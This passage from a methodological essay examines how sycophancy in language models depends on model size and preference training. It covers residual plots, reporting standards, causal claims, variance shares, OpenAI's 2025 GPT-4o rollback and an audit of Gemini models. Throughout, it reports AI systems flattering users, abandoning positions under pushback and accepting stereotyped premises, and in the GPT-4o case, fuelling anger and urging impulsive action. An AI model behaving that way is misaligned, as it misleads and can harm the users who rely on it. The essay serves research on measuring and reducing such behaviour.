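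A headline number can leave out just as much. Hong and colleagues write in their introduction that, within a family, larger models reduce sycophancy rates by up to 81.4%. This figure matches the gap between the tuned 7B and 72B Qwen models in the debates, 4.07 of the five available turns. They don't mention there that both models were post-trained, and only "up to" indicates that other comparisons gave smaller gaps.

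### A panel for the interaction

A second panel can show the interaction by itself. For each cell, calculate

residual = cell − row mean − column mean + grand mean

Subtracting the averages for a model's size and training type from its score, then adding the grand mean, leaves the interaction together with any error. For the pretrained 7B Qwen in the debates, the score is 71.4, the average of the two 7B models is 43.0, the average of the three pretrained models is 86.8, and the grand mean is 78.8. The residual is 71.4 − 43.0 − 86.8 + 78.8 = +20.4 points.

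These are the residuals for the debates, in percentage points, and for the test with unethical queries (the questions that assume a stereotype), in turns:

| Model | Debates, pretrained | Debates, tuned | Unethical queries, pretrained | Unethical queries, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +20.4 | −20.4 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −6.9 | +6.9 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −13.5 | +13.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

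No residual reaches 0.1 turns with unethical queries, but software that scales the colours to each panel separately would make the patterns in the two tests look equally strong. Dividing each residual by the range of its test is one way to fix this. The largest residual is then 20% of the range in the debates and under 2% with unethical queries.

With only two columns, the residuals at each size are equal and opposite. Each is half the difference between the tuning effect at that size and the average tuning effect. At 7B the effect was −56.9 points and the average was −16.0, so the residuals there are half of the 40.9-point gap, or 20.4 points. Quoting 20.4 as the size of the interaction would be misleading, because the tuning effects at 7B and 72B differ by 67.9 points.

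Psychologists have argued about whether to use residuals to interpret interactions. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1991), in *If you're Looking at the Cell Means*, argue for residuals because a plot of cell means mixes the interaction with the main effects unless the main effects are all zero. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) again criticize researchers who plot four group means under the label "interaction effect". *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, a reply published in *Psychological Science* in 1996, warns that interpreting residuals can lead to nonsensical conclusions.

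The Qwen panel supports that warning. Tuning lowered the 14B model's score by 2.2 points, but the tuned model's residual is +6.9 because it lost less than the average model did. A reader could mistake that residual for a benefit of tuning. The pretrained 14B model kept its side in every debate that counted, but its residual of −6.9 looks like a weakness. It is negative because adding up the average effects predicts an impossible score of 106.9%. Rosnow and Rosenthal are right about what "interaction" means in the statistical model, but most readers want to know what training did at each size, and for that they need the raw scores. The panel should go beside the main figure, not replace it.

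The residuals also provide no test when each cell has only one trained model, since that leaves no degrees of freedom for the error, as LibreTexts' *Two-factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)* notes. A chance result in one cell also changes the residuals in all the others, which can look like a pattern across the whole grid. Suppose a three-by-two grid has no interaction, but one training run happens to score 12 points too high. The panel will show +4 in that cell, −4 in the other cell of the same size, and 2 points up or down in the remaining four.

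### What to print and release

Current guidance on model evaluations covers much of what should accompany the figure, though it was written mainly for tests of ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its advice on records and uncertainty applies well here, although it excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as sycophancy tests.

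The caption should cover the following points briefly, and the data release should give them in full:

- The prompts and formats for each cell, including any example conversations that only the pretrained models saw. Prompts can change the apparent effect of size. When Hong and colleagues told the tuned Qwen models to reason as a third person called Andrew, the gap between 7B and 72B in the debates shrank from 4.07 turns to 0.91.
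- The scoring rule, with the neutral score, the treatment of unclear answers and, if a model did the judging, how often it agreed with people. The network allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to get the best from each, but wants the scoring to stay the same.
- The exact checkpoint in each cell and the training it had before. Hong and colleagues call their pretrained 70B model Llama 3.1 in one table and Llama 3.3 in another, which leaves readers to work out which it was.
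- The number of training runs per cell. "Three seeds" is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues ran two tuned models with three random seeds each, and pairs of runs matched on about 92 to 94% of outputs. Those seeds varied the answers of a finished model, so they give no information about a second training run.
- The source of the intervals. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to state which kind of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. It also warns against symmetric bars that run past possible values, which would happen to any cell near 100%.
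- The cell table as a file, with the score, the sample size and the number of excluded answers for each cell, and preferably the result for every question.

Publishing the results for each question lets readers recalculate the intervals, which are often too narrow. If a researcher asks 500 questions five times each, the 2,500 answers are not independent. Standard errors that account for this repetition can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a free library for calculating intervals from per-question results. Readers can also use these results to compare two models only on the questions both answered, or to switch from percentage points to log-odds, which they cannot do from a picture of a heatmap.

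### Rewriting the sentence

Many readers will remember only the sentence that reports the grid. This one is close to the claims in Hong and colleagues' abstract:

> Alignment tuning makes models more sycophantic, while larger models are less sycophantic.

It gives each factor one effect and mentions no test, model or number. For the Qwen debates, a better version would be:

After one objection, Qwen2.5 7B kept its assigned side in 71% of debates before post-training and 15% after. The figures were 100% and 98% for the 14B model, and 89% and 100% for the 72B model. Each figure comes from one trained model and excludes debates in which the model did not take its assigned side at first. Only the pretrained models saw example conversations beforehand.

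An abstract has less room, but it can still keep the interaction:

> After post-training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave way far more often in debates, and the largest gave way less often.

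## What must be shown before size or preference training is called the cause

A sentence can report every cell accurately and still name no cause. A researcher who goes on to call preference training "the cause" of sycophancy could mean any of these things:

- Preference training makes a difference. Changing it changes how often these models agree with users.
- Preference training is necessary. Without it, the models would not be sycophantic.
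- Preference training accounts for most of the sycophancy.

People make the same three claims about size, and a grid supports some of them much better than others.

An experiment can show directly that size or preference training makes a difference if the cells being compared differ only in that factor. The finding then applies to the models and the test in those cells.

One sycophantic model with no preference training is enough to show that preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy, and the three open pretrained models that agreed with users 71 to 72% of the time are examples. Proving that it is necessary is harder, because neutral results from pretrained models would show only that pretraining wasn't enough. Some other training might still produce the behaviour, as supervised fine-tuning seems to have done in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. For size, there is no zero condition to test,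 because every model has parameters. An experiment can show that no model below a certain size had the behaviour, but different training text might change that size.

Saying that one factor caused "most of the sycophancy" has a clear meaning only when the effects of size and preference training are additive. In one of the invented grids, the small model scores 50% with or without preference training, while the large one rises from 70% to 85% with it. The large trained model is therefore 35 points above the small pretrained one. If we enlarge the model first and then train it, size contributes 20 points and training 15. If we train it first, size contributes all 35. Averaging the two orders gives size 27.5 points and training 7.5, but this is just a convention for dividing the 15 points that appear only when both factors are present.

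Some papers seem to disagree only because they make different claims. Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the primary cause of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank and colleagues, shows that preference training affects how often OLMo 3 gives way to a challenge. These can both be right, because preference training can affect sycophancy without causing most of it.

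Yang and colleagues also infer that remedies aimed only at the preference stage may be insufficient. They may be right, but developers may be able to remove a behaviour at a different stage from the one where it arose. In Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels, preference training removed nearly all of the tendency to give way that OLMo 3 had learned earlier.

### Five requirements

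A claim about preference training or size in general needs much more evidence than a claim about one model. Researchers should be able to say all of the following:

1. They varied the blamed factor and held the other fixed. Otherwise they may credit one factor with the work of the other, for example by comparing a small pretrained model with a large assistant.
2. They showed the effect at every level of the other factor. An effect in one row can reverse in another, as the effect of tuning did in Qwen's debates.
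3. They estimated the interaction and named the scale. This stops them from mistaking a lack of room near 100% for a lack of effect, or a significant result at only one size for proof that size matters.
4. They repeated the result over training runs and model families. More runs guard against an accident in one run, but even a hundred runs of one recipe can't rule out a peculiarity of that recipe. Testing several lineages, as Yao and colleagues did, helps with the second problem.
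5. They changed the suspected ingredient directly, and the behaviour changed. "Preference training" covers prompts, answers, labels and an algorithm, so without this step they may blame the whole package for one part.

Studies miss the last requirement most often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that it is often unclear whether sycophancy grows because of the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction.

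Blank and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned OLMo 3 with DPO and with six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers. Each of the six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the sycophancy did not come from anything specific to DPO.

They also trained on only the other main part of the preference data, in which GPT-4.1 had chosen the better and worse answers from a pool written by 23 models. This produced less than half of the full increase, whereas training on the part written by the two Qwen models had produced more than the full increase. The effect therefore depends both on using a method that contrasts answers and on which models wrote those answers.

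### Purpose-built grids and released models

The requirements a study can meet depend largely on who trained the models. For a grid like Ganguli and colleagues' 88 cells, one laboratory trains every model for the study and uses the same feedback data. If two cells in a column differ, the cause is probably size or something that changes with size.

This control is imperfect because the same reward model can suit some model sizes better than others, as in Bai and colleagues' study. One laboratory's grid also covers only one training recipe, and the differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretrained models showed that the recipe can matter a lot.

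Openly documented models let outsiders make similar comparisons. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), for instance, covers Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. At each size, comparisons between stages then start from the same weights, but the same stage can still involve more training at one size than at the other.

Other released models can differ in almost any respect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 models respond when a user adds a tag such as "right?" to a question. Recent frontier models resist the tag and older models don't, but this difference doesn't establish that size or better preference training is the cause. The paper also tested four open families before and after post-training, including the intermediate stages for three of them, and found no detectable resistance at any point. It concludes that the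 frontier models may have had a training step that the open recipes lack, and that its results can't identify the step. Frontier models may also differ in size and data, so even the existence of such a step is a conjecture.

The open families do support the narrower claim that preference training can make a considerable difference to a 32-billion-parameter model, at least with one recipe and one test. Post-training increased agreement with a user's stated opinion in all four families. The increase was sharpest in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating an opinion grew from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage.

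### Why variance shares don't divide responsibility

Many readers will still want a percentage for each factor. These percentages usually come from analysis of variance, which divides the variation among the cells into parts associated with size, training and their interaction. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that such percentages don't measure how much each factor is responsible for the result. He was writing about genes and environment, at a time when some people took a trait's high heritability as a sign that changing the environment would do little good.

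Lewontin begins with two workers building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting bricks. But if one worker only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is a meaningless way to divide the credit. When causes interact, we can't separate their contributions either. In the OLMo 3 experiments, for example, we can't state what the contrasting method contributed without mentioning the choice of answers, or vice versa.

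Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation in sycophancy among a particular set of models is associated with differences in training. This avoids the absurd question of how much of a single model's sycophancy comes from training. Lewontin calls the method a "local analysis" because the result depends on which cases are in the set.

Here is an invented grid, with agreement in percent:

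| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50 | 70 |
| 10 billion | 60 | 80 |
| 100 billion | 90 | 90 |

Suppose one team tests only the two smaller sizes. The grand mean is 65. The column averages are 55 and 75, each 10 points away from it, and the row averages are 60 and 70, each 5 points away. Variance uses squared distances, so training gets 100 and size gets 25. Training therefore accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance, with nothing left for the interaction. Other teams that test other sizes get quite different shares:

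| Sizes tested | Share for size | Share for training | Share for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 billion | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 and 100 billion | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All three | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training is the main factor for the first team and a minor one for the others, even though every team's arithmetic is correct and the same model has the same score in all their data. The first team might also conclude that size and training don't interact, which is true only within the range it studied. Lewontin warns that studies over a restricted range tend to underestimate interactions.

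Making every model alike in one factor can also change the variance by an amount quite different from that factor's share. The variance of all six cells is 222, and preference training's share of it is 20%. If none of the models had preference training, the scores would be 50, 60 and 90, and the variance would rise 30% to 289. If all of them had it, the scores would be 70, 80 and 90, and the variance would fall 70% to 67.

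Lewontin makes an exception for factors whose effects add, because training then has the same effect at every size. But even then, each factor's share of the variance depends on which sizes are tested. Suppose training adds 10 points at every size and each tenfold increase in size adds another 10. A team that tests two sizes a factor of ten apart will attribute half the variance to each factor, but if it also tests a third size ten times larger, it will attribute 73% to size.

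Lewontin concluded that the simple analysis of variance had "no use at all" in human genetics. The sociologist Jeremy Freese (2006) thinks this went too far. He writes in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* that estimates describing one population are "perfectly meaningful and possibly useful" to people who recognize that they describe one population.

A regulator might want to know whether size or developer better predicts agreement scores among the assistants now on sale. Variance shares can describe this if the sample matches the market. A grid with equal numbers of pretrained-only and preference-trained models doesn't match it, since few people use pretrained-only models. If every assistant on sale has had preference training, that training explains none of the variation among them, even if it raised every score by 30 points.

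Freese accepts Lewontin's main point, that dividing up variance does little to explain how causes work. A developer deciding whether to change the preference data needs to know how the change would affect a particular model, and a share of variance doesn't provide that.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the training of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

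OpenAI traced the problem to the combination of a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes involving memory and fresher data. It believes that together these weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

This is good evidence that changing feedback training can change how sycophantic a given model is. Each of these updates involves new post-training, which doesn't normally alter a model's size, so size is an unlikely explanation. According to OpenAI, the restored version gave more balanced answers.

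The rollback can't show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. OpenAI suspects the combination, since each change had looked beneficial individually. With three changes, a full test for that interaction would need eight versions of the model, covering every combination from none of the changes to all three. OpenAI reports no sycophancy score for any of them. It had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, and its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but their impressions don't measure the size of the effect.

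OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

The case for necessity is even weaker, because people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, which suggests that the update made an existing problem worse. OpenAI doesn't say what its main reward signal measured. If that signal also came from people's preferences, then preference training had been restraining sycophancy in GPT-4o before it increased it.

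Simon Willison, a blogger, compared the system prompts from before and after the Sunday fix and blamed the old one, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later said that this phrase had not caused the problem, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround that had still removed much of the harm. Reducing a problem by changing the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the prompt caused it.

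### The Gemini audit

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports many more numbers than OpenAI's account but does not link them to any change in training. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight released versions from three generations, and a Gemini model scored the 8,830 answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. With no special instructions, the average score was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0.

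In his discussion, Keough writes that "RLHF-style training instills a prior toward user validation" and that greater capability does not address this prior. His design can't support this claim because he never varied preference training. He varied the model's generation, its class (such as Flash or the larger Pro) and the system prompt, and every model he tested was a finished assistant. Google could have changed the pretraining text, the supervised fine-tuning, the preference training or all of them between generations. RLHF may well be part of the explanation, but the audit gives no particular reason to favor it over the other possible causes.

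For prompts that demanded praise, Keough found that an instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average score from 3.27 to 1.28. He concludes, partly from this result, that the susceptibility is an "alignment artifact" introduced by training objectives. The comparison is a sound test of system prompts because the models and questions stayed the same, but it provides no evidence about training. Hoscilowicz's pretrained Qwen3 models, which had no preference training, also responded strongly to instructions in the prompt.

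Keough treats size and preference training as one factor. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which he describes as the smallest model, scored lowest on demands for praise, at 2.41. He suggests that smaller, "less RLHF-optimized" models may be less susceptible to this kind of prompt. But he doesn't report how much RLHF any of the models had, so we can't tell which of the two matters. The pattern also doesn't hold in the next generation, where Flash-Lite scored higher (3.88) than Flash (3.66).

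Keough is more careful in his results section. Averaged over all system prompts, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) and slightly less so in 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). He says his design doesn't identify the mechanism behind the 2.5 result. He mentions a switch to DPO as a possible reason for the later reversal, but says he can't confirm any change in Google's methods.

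The first version of the paper estimated the interaction between generation and model class over all three generations. That calculation was invalid because generation 2.0 had no Pro model, so the corrected estimate uses only generations 2.5 and 3.0. No similar correction is possible for preference training, because the audit includes only one level of it. Testing the claim about RLHF would require giving the same 350 prompts to versions of one Gemini model that differ only in their preference training.
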